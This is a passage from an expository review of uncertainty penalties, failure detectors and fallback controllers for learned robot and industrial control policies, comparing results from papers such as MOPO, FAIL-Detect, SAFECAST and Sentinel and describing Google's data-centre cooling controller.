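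Good calibration doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model gives a range for the result of each plan, and 95% of these ranges contain the true result, with misses equally often too high and too low. A planner compares 100 plans that are in fact equally good, with ranges of equal width and independent errors, and picks the plan with the highest prediction. There is a 92% chance that this plan's true result lies below its range. The ranges therefore contain the true result for 95% of all plans but only 8% of the plans the planner picks.

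Real plans differ in quality and share many of their errors, so the effect is usually weaker. But an engineer who checked the ranges against held-out recordings would see only the 95%. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that average calibration does not establish calibration for the plans a machine selects. Testing that requires running the finished policy and checking the ranges against the data it collects.

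### A penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, brought this kind of caution to neural networks that learn from fixed recordings. Their method trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and the reward, then trains a policy in short imagined runs that start from recorded states. In those runs, the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes

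*r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*),

where *u* estimates the model's error and λ sets how heavily that error counts.

Suppose a gentle push has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while a hard push that rarely occurs in the recordings has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 4.1. With no penalty, the policy learns the hard push. With λ = 1, the scores are 4.9 and 3.9, so it learns the gentle one. With λ = 0.5, they are 4.95 and 5.95, so it learns the hard push again. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.75. Unlike a ban on unfamiliar actions, the penalty therefore still allows one if its predicted gain is large enough.

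Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee much like Jin and colleagues' guarantee for pessimism, but the guarantee does not cover the estimate they use in practice. They set *u* to the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. This spread includes randomness in the outcomes themselves, so the method also penalises actions whose results are random but well covered by the data. They leave λ for the user to choose and advise a larger value if *u* tends to underestimate the error.

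They compared MOPO with MBPO, the method they built it on, which has no penalty. Wang, Cheng and colleagues point out in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) that MBPO already has some protection, because it keeps imagined runs short so that errors have less time to build up. The tests used 12 sets of recordings from three simulated running and hopping bodies. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO did better on 11 of the 12 sets and averaged 36.7, against 23.5 for MBPO.

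The exception was a one-legged hopper with recordings partly from an expert. MOPO scored 23.7 there and MBPO 56.0, while a policy that imitated the recordings scored 111.9. MOPO also did poorly on some recordings from a single half-trained policy. On one set, for a two-legged walker, it scored 17.8, while a method that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour and uses no model of the dynamics scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that the recordings from half-trained policies had too little variety for the model to learn from.

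The penalty's advantage was clearest on a task that required new behaviour. The recordings showed a simulated four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, and the policy had to make it run at 30 degrees to that direction. MOPO earned an average reward of 2,531, MBPO earned 14, and the best run in the recordings would have earned 2,312. The penalty therefore still allowed the policy to improve on the behaviour in the recordings.

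COMBO, a later method by several of the same researchers, drops explicit uncertainty estimates and instead lowers the estimated value of states that the model generates. *Towards Safe World Models* cites the COMBO paper's finding that unreliable uncertainty estimates impair performance in some settings.

### A four-legged robot

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied the penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. In this paper, *u* is the disagreement between five outputs of a network that predicts the robot's next state. On recorded runs, this disagreement grew along with the prediction error as the network predicted further ahead.

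They then trained walking policies with different values of λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in imagined runs, but under the dynamics used for evaluation the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or above, it mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. With λ = 1, it walked well. Li and colleagues list having to tune λ for each task as a limitation of the method.

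The penalty also mattered more in some tasks than in others. In a simulated reaching task for a robot arm, policies trained without the penalty did well enough when the data had good coverage. In the walking tasks, such policies made the robots fall or collide. A reaching arm that misses can usually try again, while a walking robot has to keep its balance at every step. Li and colleagues also trained a walking policy on about an hour of recordings of the real robot and ran it on that robot.

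Zymla, Thiele and Pitz repeated the simulated experiment in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (September 2026), using their own recordings and their own version of the code. Without a penalty, the policy reached a higher imagined reward and visited more uncertain states. Raising λ reduced both. It also narrowed the gap between the imagined reward and the reward in the simulator, as it had for Li and colleagues.

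A narrower gap between imagined and simulated reward does not necessarily mean that the robot walks better. If the imagined reward falls from 10 to 6 while the simulated reward stays at 5, the gap shrinks from 5 to 1, but the robot walks no better. The narrower gap does let engineers trust the imagined reward more when they decide whether a policy is ready to try. The earlier comparison, in which the robot failed at low λ and walked at λ = 1, is better evidence that a penalty improves walking.

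Zymla and colleagues also tested the earlier team's released model on their own recordings of the same kind of robot. Its predictions were about as inaccurate as always guessing the average state. A model can thus fail badly even on the kind of robot it was trained on when the recordings come from somewhere else.

### Avoiding pedestrians

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, applied a penalty while the controller was running. Their simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting a moving pedestrian. At each step it considered 11 directions. For each of them, five networks with 20 dropout passes apiece produced 100 estimates of the probability of a collision. The vehicle chose the direction with the lowest value of

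200 × (variance of the estimates) + 25 × (their average) + 2 × (time to the goal).

If the 100 estimates for a direction typically differ from their average by 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and adds 2 to the cost, as much as one extra unit of travel time. The estimates disagreed most for directions towards an unfamiliar obstacle, so the vehicle gave such obstacles more room. Lütjens and colleagues preferred this to switching abruptly to a backup controller, which can make a vehicle's movements unpredictable and uncomfortable. They also point out that stopping is not always safe, for example on a highway.

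They trained the vehicle on clean observations of cooperative pedestrians, then tested it with four kinds of sensor fault. The comparison vehicle was the same except that its variance weight was zero.

| Test condition | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with the vehicle without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Noise added to position and speed | 0.82 | Fewer |
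| Pedestrian's speed hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| One observation in five missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Pedestrian's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The uncertainty estimate rose under every fault, but the size of the rise did not predict how much the penalty helped. When observations were missing, the estimate more than quintupled and the penalty did not reduce collisions, though the vehicle with the penalty reached the goal sooner. The penalty helped under added noise, which raised the estimate least.

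In another test, the vehicle met pedestrians who made no effort to avoid it, and the uncertainty estimate hardly rose. Such pedestrians were the danger that had motivated the project, whose opening example is an uncooperative pedestrian on a personal vehicle.

Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations for the low uncertainty estimate. Cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far from the vehicle, so uncooperative ones may have resembled what the networks were trained on. Alternatively, dropout may have been overconfident, as it was in several of the detection tests. The estimate was correct if the vehicle avoided both groups equally reliably, but too low if the vehicle hit uncooperative pedestrians more often.

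### Switching to a safe driving policy

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, tested switching between two policies for a simulated car. The car shares a four-lane highway with 50 others and has to drive as fast as possible for 40 seconds without a collision. One policy learned to drive fast and avoid collisions, and the other only to avoid collisions. The car's speed stayed between 20 and 30 metres per second in training, but the tests raised the upper limit to 40 and then 50.

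A separate network predicts how close the nearest car will be three steps later. The program keeps a running margin of error for this prediction. Whenever the prediction misses by more than the margin, the margin grows, and otherwise it shrinks by a ninth as much. These changes balance when about one prediction in ten misses by more than the margin. If the predicted danger plus the margin exceeds a threshold, the safe policy drives.

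Unlike an alarm threshold set from past runs, this margin adapts when conditions change. However, it adapts only after some predictions have gone wrong, and it requires the true distance soon after each prediction. Its theoretical guarantee covers the long-run rate of bad predictions, not collisions, and holds only if the fallback safe policy eventually makes bad predictions less frequent.

Huang and colleagues also trained driving agents that received the prediction and the margin as inputs, hoping the agents would learn to slow down by themselves. The table shows the average duration of the runs and the car's speed.

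| Controller | Speeds as in training (20–30 m/s) | Up to 40 m/s | Up to 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s |
| Agent trained with the prediction only | 32.7 s at 29.3 m/s | 19.4 s at 34.5 m/s | 20.3 s at 34.1 m/s |
| Agent trained with prediction and margin | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s |
| Hand-made switch | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

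The margin helped the trained agent somewhat at speeds up to 40 but not at speeds up to 50. Three more agents, which were penalised in training for large margins or for large margins near other cars, lasted only 13 to 18 seconds at speeds up to 40, less than the fast policy alone. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the margin always being small during training, which contained nothing unfamiliar, so the agents never learned what to do when it was large. The engineers who wrote the switch already knew what a large margin meant, so they didn't need examples.

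This is a plausible explanation, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The switch could use a second policy, trained only to avoid collisions, that the agents didn't have. It also drove about a third more slowly than the fast policy at speeds up to 40, which would reduce crashes by itself.

Huang and colleagues addressed the second problem by varying the switching threshold and repeating the test with other uncertainty estimates, including an ensemble and dropout, and with the prediction alone. For runs of equal length, the switch with the margin allowed higher speeds than any of these alternatives, so its advantage came from better timing as well as slower driving.

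The team also tried the switch on a real four-legged robot that followed marked paths using a camera. The robot slowed down when the program predicted that the camera would lose track of its position. Over three runs per path, the robot followed the paths more accurately than with the prediction alone but usually took a little longer.

### Exploring from a cautious policy

A policy that always avoids unfamiliar states never learns about them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOOPER, a method that combines a fallback with deliberate exploration of such states. It starts with a policy that is safe but performs modestly, such as one from a simulator. Collisions and other violations add to a total for each run, and the average total must stay within a set limit.

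Before each action, the program adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the run, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted cost is 3. An uncertainty penalty of 5 brings the sum to 12, so the action is blocked. Once more data have reduced the penalty to 2, the sum is 9 and the learner may try the action.

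Between real runs, the learner practises in imagined ones, where it gets a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. The bonus draws it towards states from which it can learn the most, while the check on real actions keeps exploration within the budget. Each imagined run ends where the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner is credited with a deliberately low estimate of the reward that policy would then have earned. The learner therefore does best by finding routes that need no takeover. In two simulated tasks, the cautious policy took over less often as training went on. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending imagined runs early, costs stayed high.

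If the cautious policy is safe and the true dynamics always lie within the model's stated uncertainty, then with high probability the method provably respects the budget throughout training and approaches the best safe policy. In the experiments, an ensemble of neural networks estimated that uncertainty, and the second assumption was not guaranteed to hold.

SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five simulated tasks in the main comparison, and no other method that did so performed better. The team then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and stayed within the budget. The budget limits the average cost, so it allows an occasional collision, which matters little when a model car hits a tyre.

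### How much caution to use

In Schneider's experiment, the first cautious trial had a cost about 6,100 higher than the third. Dropping the pole adds a million, so the extra cost is justified if caution lowers the chance of a drop by more than 0.6 percentage points. A factory could make the same calculation using the price of a ruined batch. For the simulated car, caution at familiar speeds reduced its speed by 17% and lengthened the average run from 33.6 to 38.7 seconds. When speeds could reach 40, caution reduced its speed by 32% and nearly doubled the length of the run. Whether either trade-off is acceptable depends on how bad a collision is.

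Caution can also interfere with learning. Lütjens and colleagues trained a vehicle to get around an obstacle close to its starting point. With a constant penalty on uncertainty, the vehicle never found the way round, and 80% of runs ended in a collision. They solved this by rewarding uncertainty early in training and penalising it later, which is reasonable in a simulator but would be reckless with real pedestrians.

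Wendl and colleagues found a milder version of the same conflict. Strengthening the uncertainty penalty kept the controller within its safety limit more reliably but reduced performance. The choice of fallback also affected learning speed. In one task, a competing method that braked whenever uncertainty was high stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose fallback could already navigate to a goal.

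The hardest choice is the value of λ. In a simulator, researchers can try several values and keep the one that works. A real walking robot would fall with λ = 0.5, and with the more cautious λ = 2 it may stand still. Schneider's planner and SOOPER avoid part of this problem because they keep collecting data, so the penalty shrinks where they have more data. A policy trained once on fixed recordings cannot reduce the penalty this way.

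Changing λ cannot correct an uncertainty estimate that stays low where it should be high. If the networks' estimates had stayed low around uncooperative pedestrians, doubling λ would have made the vehicle more cautious when its sensors were noisy but changed little around the pedestrians.

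## Experiments with failure warnings on robot arms

Most robots in recent experiments with failure warnings are arms that fold, stack, wipe and carry things on a table. Their policies turn camera images, and often a written instruction, into a short sequence of movements. Some policies learn a single task from demonstrations. Others, called vision-language-action models, start from a network already trained on images and text, then train on recordings from many robots. Developers usually then fine-tune these models, or train them a little further, on the tasks they will perform. A prominent example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Vision-language-action models learn from far more varied data than any single-task policy, so they are the best test of whether broader training makes warnings unnecessary.

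### How far success falls in new conditions

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tests π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which makes controlled changes to the scenes in LIBERO's simulated household tasks. The table gives the success rate over 500 runs in each condition.

| Group of tasks | Objects moved | Surroundings changed | Objects' appearance changed |
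|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 43.8% | 42.2% | 97.8% |
| Different objects | 21.0% | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| Different goals | 32.8% | 51.6% | 84.8% |
| Long tasks | 11.0% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

On the long tasks with nothing changed, π0.5 succeeded in 95.4% of runs. It often coped with new colours, textures and sizes, but did very badly when the objects were moved. In one failed run, the robot picked up a bowl correctly and then set it down where the plate had been in the original scene, apparently because it had memorised that location.

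Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, report a similar pattern for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. It succeeded in 85% of runs on the original LIBERO tasks, 85% with reworded instructions and 4% with the objects moved. They used a version fine-tuned on LIBERO, and the fine-tuning may have taught it the objects' original positions. If so, the result may reflect the effects of narrow fine-tuning as much as those of broad training.

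Izzo and colleagues also fine-tuned SmolVLA, a smaller model, on 100 recordings from a real arm and ran it 30 times in each of three conditions. It succeeded 27 times with familiar objects, 11 times when unfamiliar objects lay nearby, and twice when the tasks involved new objects and ambiguous instructions.

Generalist policies can also work in places they have never seen. Physical Intelligence's 2025 report on π0.5 describes robots cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried two related models in their own laboratory without further training. In early trials, π0 never succeeded, while a variant called π0-FAST sometimes did. Broad training can therefore help a policy work in a new room, but not reliably, and a success rate of 11% with rearranged objects leaves many failures for a monitor to detect.

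### How FAIL-Detect works

Even a simple task can go wrong in many ways. A robot that has to put a square nut on a peg may fail to pick up the nut, drop it early, drop it late or leave it tilted. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns from successful runs only. It scores each moment of a run and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

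They tried several scores, and the most consistent came from a flow network, which learns to turn observations into random noise. An observation *O* is a list of numbers that describes the camera images and the state of the robot. In the nut task the list has 274 numbers, and in a task with a real spill it has 6,732. Training pairs each observation with random noise *Z* and teaches the network to predict the difference *Z* − *O* from any point on the straight line between them. During a run, the program adds the network's prediction at the start of that line, *f*(*O*), to the new observation and takes the squared length of the result:

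score = ‖*O* + *f*(*O*)‖².

Xu and colleagues interpret the sum as an estimate of the noise, and a large value as a sign that the observation is improbable. The score can also be read more simply as a prediction error, much like the one in random network distillation. At the start of the line, the network has no information about which noise the observation is paired with. The noise averages zero, so the best prediction is −*O*. If an observation were a single number, a familiar value of 3 would get a prediction near −3 and a score near 0. For an unfamiliar value of 9, the network might predict −5, which gives a score of 16.

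The threshold changes during the run because some stages of a task produce higher scores than others even when all goes well. At each moment, it equals the average score from one group of successful runs plus a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin using how far scores in a second group of successful runs typically rise above that average, and the margin is meant to limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs. For example, if the average score is 10 while the arm reaches for the nut and 40 while it grasps it, a margin of 8 puts the threshold at 18 during the reach and 48 during the grasp. A score of 30 would then trigger an alarm only during the reach. With a constant threshold of 48, it would not trigger one at either stage.

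The simulated tests used four tasks from robomimic, with at least 1,000 runs per condition for the main policy. In half of the conditions, the camera jumped up by 10 centimetres partway through the run. On real robots, a pair of arms had to fold a red towel twice and push it to a corner of the table, or set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. Xu and colleagues disturbed these tasks in three ways: a person pulled the towel after the first fold, the towel started out crumpled with a blue spatula beside it, or the cloth for the spill was green instead of white or grey. Each condition on the real robots had at most 50 test runs.

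FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so guessing gives 50%. The FAIL-Detect averages use whichever score did best in each condition. An engineer has to choose a score in advance and should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The flow score did best in more than half of the simulated comparisons and in 7 of 12 on the real arms.

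STAC, one of the two main alternatives, samples 256 possible plans at each step and measures how much they differ from the previous batch. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for the flow score, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the tests on real robots. The other alternative measures the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 clusters of training data. It was the best method in only one of the 12 real-robot comparisons.

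The moving threshold itself made a large difference to the timing of alarms. In the nut task, where a successful run took 151 steps on average, STAC with its usual fixed threshold raised alarms after an average of 352 steps. With a moving threshold and the same score, STAC raised them after an average of 119 steps. On the task of moving a can, however, the moving threshold made STAC less accurate.

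Most of FAIL-Detect's alarms came before a successful run would have ended, but many came at the moment of the accident. Its score jumped as a nut slipped from the gripper, or as two arms dropped a hammer they were passing between them. Such an alarm is early enough to stop the robot from carrying on with an empty gripper, but it would be too late to save a fragile object.

### What later detectors measure

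The flow score uses only the observation, so it cannot detect when the policy chooses odd movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals from inside a vision-language-action model. The first is the Mahalanobis distance between the network's last-layer features and those from the fine-tuning data. The random noise that starts each plan also affects these features, so the detector uses the same noise every time.

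The second signal measures how much successive plans disagree. Suppose a robot plans ten movements, carries out five and then plans again. The last five movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. If they disagree for long, the policy is probably failing. The detector divides the disagreement by the robot's speed, because a one-centimetre error matters more in slow, precise work.

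VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either plan disagreement or feature distance is high. Seligmann and colleagues tested it with two policies on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy and task. They scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught, over all thresholds, and is 1 for a perfect detector. With π0.5 in a long kitchen task, plan disagreement scored 0.99, feature distance 0.62 and the combination 0.74. In a task with a drawer, the scores were 0.62, 0.69 and 0.68. The combination was often not the best choice for a given task, but it protected against relying on the wrong signal, and it added only 1 to 3 milliseconds per decision.

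Lee and Har's method makes small random changes to a model's weights and measures how much its planned movements change. If the training data strongly determine what to do in a situation, slightly different weights should give nearly the same plan. The method uses the original model and four altered copies, all starting from the same noise, to separate doubt about the model from ordinary variety in its behaviour, such as picking up a cup from the left or the right. On all 12 groups of tasks in LIBERO-PRO, it ranked failed runs above successful ones more reliably than sampling several plans from the unaltered model did.

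For a test on a real arm, Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 to put a green cup in a box, then gave it a black cup. Random network distillation, a simpler method, reached a balanced accuracy of 91% over 50 runs, against 83% for the altered weights. In simulation, the altered weights had done better, with 76% against 63%. They suggest that novelty may be more closely tied to failure when a robot has only one task.

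SAFE, a detector from 2025, uses failed runs as well as successful ones to train a small network, called a probe, to estimate the risk of failure from the policy's internal features. Each step's only label is the outcome of the whole run. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this mislabels much normal behaviour. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the probe learns to treat the good grasp as a sign of failure too.

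SAFECAST keeps SAFE's probe but adds runs with altered scenes and instructions to train it and set the threshold. Rajaprakash and colleagues put extra objects on the tabletop, changed the background and reworded the commands, then ran the policy again. The table shows F1 scores for detecting failures, averaged over nine alarm settings.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
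|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm on every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every case. But on the real arm with π0, an alarm that always sounds did better than both. Its F1 score was 0.73 because about 58% of those runs failed. Such an alarm is useless in practice, so F1 is a poor measure when failures are this common. The average also includes alarm settings that nobody would choose, which may lower the scores of SAFE and SAFECAST. Even so, SAFECAST's gain over SAFE, from 0.41 to 0.54, is weak evidence that it would be useful on that robot.

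### Comparisons on LIBERO

Several teams have tested failure detectors on LIBERO or LIBERO-PRO. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, with a dash where the team reported no figure or the figure isn't comparable. "New tasks" are tasks not used to fit the detectors.

| Detector | OpenVLA, same tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO-PRO | π0.5, LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
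| Distance to clusters of training data | 53% | 49% | – | – | 57% |
| Random network distillation | 53% | 51% | – | – | 63% |
| FAIL-Detect's flow score | 66% | 55% | 66% | 75% | – |
| Altered weights | – | – | – | – | 76% |
| SAFE | – | – | 76% | 90% | – |
| Izzo and colleagues' detector | – | – | 84% | 94% | – |

The first two columns come from Park and colleagues, the next two from Izzo and colleagues, and the last from Lee and Har. Only figures in the same column are directly comparable, because the policies and test runs differ between columns.

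In the π0 columns, the two detectors trained on failed runs beat the flow score, which was trained without them. On new tasks, the flow score fell to nearly chance, possibly because it marks every run of a new task as unfamiliar, whether the robot is succeeding or failing.

When π0 fails in 96% of runs with moved objects, a detector can score well just by detecting that the objects have moved, which is easier than telling a good run from a bad one within the same condition. The higher figures on LIBERO-PRO therefore don't necessarily mean that detectors work better in changed conditions. Keller and colleagues' comparison across tasks had the same weakness.

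### Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) shows the difference between novelty and failure in a test where two simulated arms had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in the demonstrations and in 41% of runs with boxes of other sizes. A detector that compared the policy's image features with those from past successes flagged every run with an unfamiliar box, including the successful ones. It caught only a quarter of the failures with familiar boxes.

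STAC did much better because it checks the policy's plans rather than the box. With unusual boxes, it caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 7% of successes. When a policy can handle a larger box, its plans stay consistent, but when it can't, they tend to change from one step to the next.

But a robot can also fail without moving erratically, for example by stalling, drifting away or putting an object in the wrong place. In tests made up mostly of such failures, STAC caught only 44%. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, therefore adds a vision-language model that uses video of the run to judge whether the robot is making progress. Together they caught 93%, and the share of false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. The video model was less good at detecting erratic movements, catching 77% of them. It also needed the whole video, since it classified every run as a failure when given a single image.

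The main video model in these tests was GPT-4o, from 2024, which took an average of 14 seconds to answer. Newer models may be faster and more accurate. A slow answer matters less when a robot has stalled than when it is about to hit something, so Sentinel relies on STAC for urgent alarms. On a real robot that had to push a chair under a table, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures and the video model detected 9. Together they detected all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

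A policy's internal features can help predict a failure even when its movements do not. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success from 57 runs in 100 to 17. They then trained a probe on the internal features to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed runs, the probe ranked a step shortly before the failure above an earlier one 97% of the time. Ranking steps by how much OpenVLA's chosen movements differed across slightly shifted images was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

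The 97% is too high an estimate of how well the probe would work on new runs, because the test used the same tasks and starting positions as the training. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering it, the figure fell to 69%. Despite its high ranking score, the best probe also gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on runs with unaltered images. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold so that 5% of steps would exceed it, and a run has hundreds of steps. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images.

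Altered images did not cause those 43 failures, so a detector of unusual images would not be expected to flag them. Yet OpenVLA had no failures in 100 runs with altered colours and the same starting positions. It is hard to see why wrong colours would help, so the success rates in this study deserve some caution.

On the real arms, FAIL-Detect often raised false alarms when a policy succeeded in unfamiliar conditions. One policy wiped up the spill in 38 of 50 runs with the green cloth, and the towel-folding policy succeeded in 29 of 50 runs from a crumpled start. With a threshold set in familiar conditions, most of the scores that Xu and colleagues tried flagged many of these successful runs, in some cases nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues observe that the runs were often slow and jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. That is reasonable if jerky motion is dangerous,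 but not if only the result matters.

They also tried setting the threshold from successful runs in the changed conditions. This requires collecting successful runs with the green cloth before using the monitor on it, which is possible only when the change is planned.

The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's sampled plans scatter instead of forming a few clear groups. Requiring both signals is meant to prevent false alarms when the robot succeeds in an unfamiliar scene. VLA-FAIL and Sentinel raise an alarm if either of their signals is high. Suppose each of two signals catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of successes, and their errors are independent. Requiring both catches 64% of failures and flags 1% of successes, while accepting either catches 96%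 and flags 19%. The better rule depends on whether a missed failure is worse than an unnecessary stop.

### What the robot does after a warning

Most of these experiments evaluated the alarms but did not test any response to them. Seligmann and colleagues did not test handing control to a person, which they left for future work, and Lee and Har scored their real runs from recordings.

An earlier experiment did test a response. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, blended a learned policy with a hand-built controller, weighting each by its certainty. If the policy proposes an action *a* with variance σ² and the controller proposes *b* with variance τ², the robot carries out

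(τ²*a* + σ²*b*) / (σ² + τ²).

If the policy outputs 10 and the controller outputs 2, both with a variance of 1, the robot uses 6. If the policy's variance rises to 9 in an unfamiliar state, the robot uses 2.8, which is close to the controller's output. On two real tasks, blending the two did better than using either alone. Blending requires a hand-built controller that can do at least part of the task, and no simple one exists for folding towels.

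The method in *Act, Think or Abstain* uses a detector and needs no second controller. Before the robot moves, the detector examines the first image and the instruction and chooses one of three responses. If the task looks familiar, the robot acts. If it looks very unfamiliar, the robot does nothing. If it falls between the two, the model describes the scene, adds the description to its instruction and checks again. If the task still doesn't look familiar, the robot abstains.

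Izzo and colleagues ran SmolVLA with and without this method on the real arm, 30 times in each condition.

| Condition | Successes without the method | Successes with it | Runs attempted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 27 | 29 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar objects nearby | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| New objects and ambiguous instructions | 2 | 4 | 5 |

When the robot could decline tasks, it succeeded in 48 of the 50 runs it attempted, compared with 40 of 90 when it attempted everything. This is stronger evidence than the rise in total successes from 40 to 48, which could easily be chance with so few runs. By Izzo and colleagues' count, the robot would have failed 34 of the 40 tasks it declined. The average run time fell from 171 seconds to 71, mainly because the robot no longer spent minutes on hopeless attempts.

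Abstaining is a good fallback for an arm on a table, where an unstarted task does no harm, but it would not help a robot already carrying something hot. The method also runs only once, before the first movement, so it would not detect a person pulling the towel halfway through the task. A monitor like FAIL-Detect could catch failures during the rest of the run, but the robot would still need a safe way to stop.

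### Small tests and local thresholds

Real robots are slow to test, and these experiments recorded few failures. Sentinel caught all 10 failures with the chair, but a detector that misses a quarter of failures on average would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 10. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests with the green cloth, only two of the 20 test runs failed, so a detector could catch only 0%, 50% or 100% of the failures.

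For some of the real tasks, they also set the threshold's margin from as few as 12 successful runs, but guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% takes at least 19. With 12, even setting the threshold at the highest past score only guarantees a rate of at most about 8%.

All the disturbances were staged and mild, such as a spatula on the table or a cup of another colour. These are easy to arrange and safe to repeat. The experiments did not include a loose joint, a dirty lens or a child reaching for the towel, and success with a black cup is weak evidence of success in any of these cases.

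Settings that work in simulation may fail on a real arm. Lee and Har found that the best size for their random changes to the weights was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on their real arm, where a size of 0.3 scored worse than guessing. They used 10 failed runs to help choose 0.1, so even a method that needs no training may need some failures to tune it.

Rajaprakash and colleagues reduced the amount of local data needed by training SAFECAST's probe entirely in simulation and using real runs only to set its threshold. This worked better than using their small set of real runs for both steps, but the threshold still had to come from the robot it would monitor.

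## The record of systems in everyday use

Researchers choose the disturbances in a laboratory test and usually stop after a few hundred runs. A system in everyday use works for months or years and meets conditions nobody planned. Two deployments have enough public documentation to compare with the argument's premises. In one, a learned program runs cooling equipment, and ordinary controls take over if the program fails. In the other, driverless taxis send requests for help to people.

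### Google's cooling controller

Pumps, chillers and cooling towers keep the thousands of servers in Google's data centres from overheating. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for this equipment. Operators had to apply the settings by hand and found this took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that the program now controlled the cooling directly in several data centres.

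Every five minutes, the program reads thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It discards any combination in which it has low confidence. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the operators' written limits. The data centre's control system then checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them.

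Operators can switch the program off at any time, and it automatically gives up control if it breaks a limit. In either case, the rules that would otherwise run the plant take over gradually, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% when direct control began nine months earlier. They measured the savings against the data centres' past performance, so other changes over the same period may account for part of them. They had confined the program to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

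### Uncertainty estimates and hard limits

A later system for commercial buildings shows in more detail how the two kinds of protection work together. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of the system at two plants that chill water for air conditioning. One served a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The system's core algorithm is similar to the one used in Google's data centres.

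Fifty-nine of the limits apply directly to the program's commands, such as the temperature setting of a chiller. The program can guarantee that it respects these limits because it chooses the commands. Another 24 limits apply to later measurements, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. These measurements also depend on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs, so the program has to predict them.

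An ensemble of ten networks makes the predictions. For a measurement with an upper limit, the program considers a combination of settings only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit.

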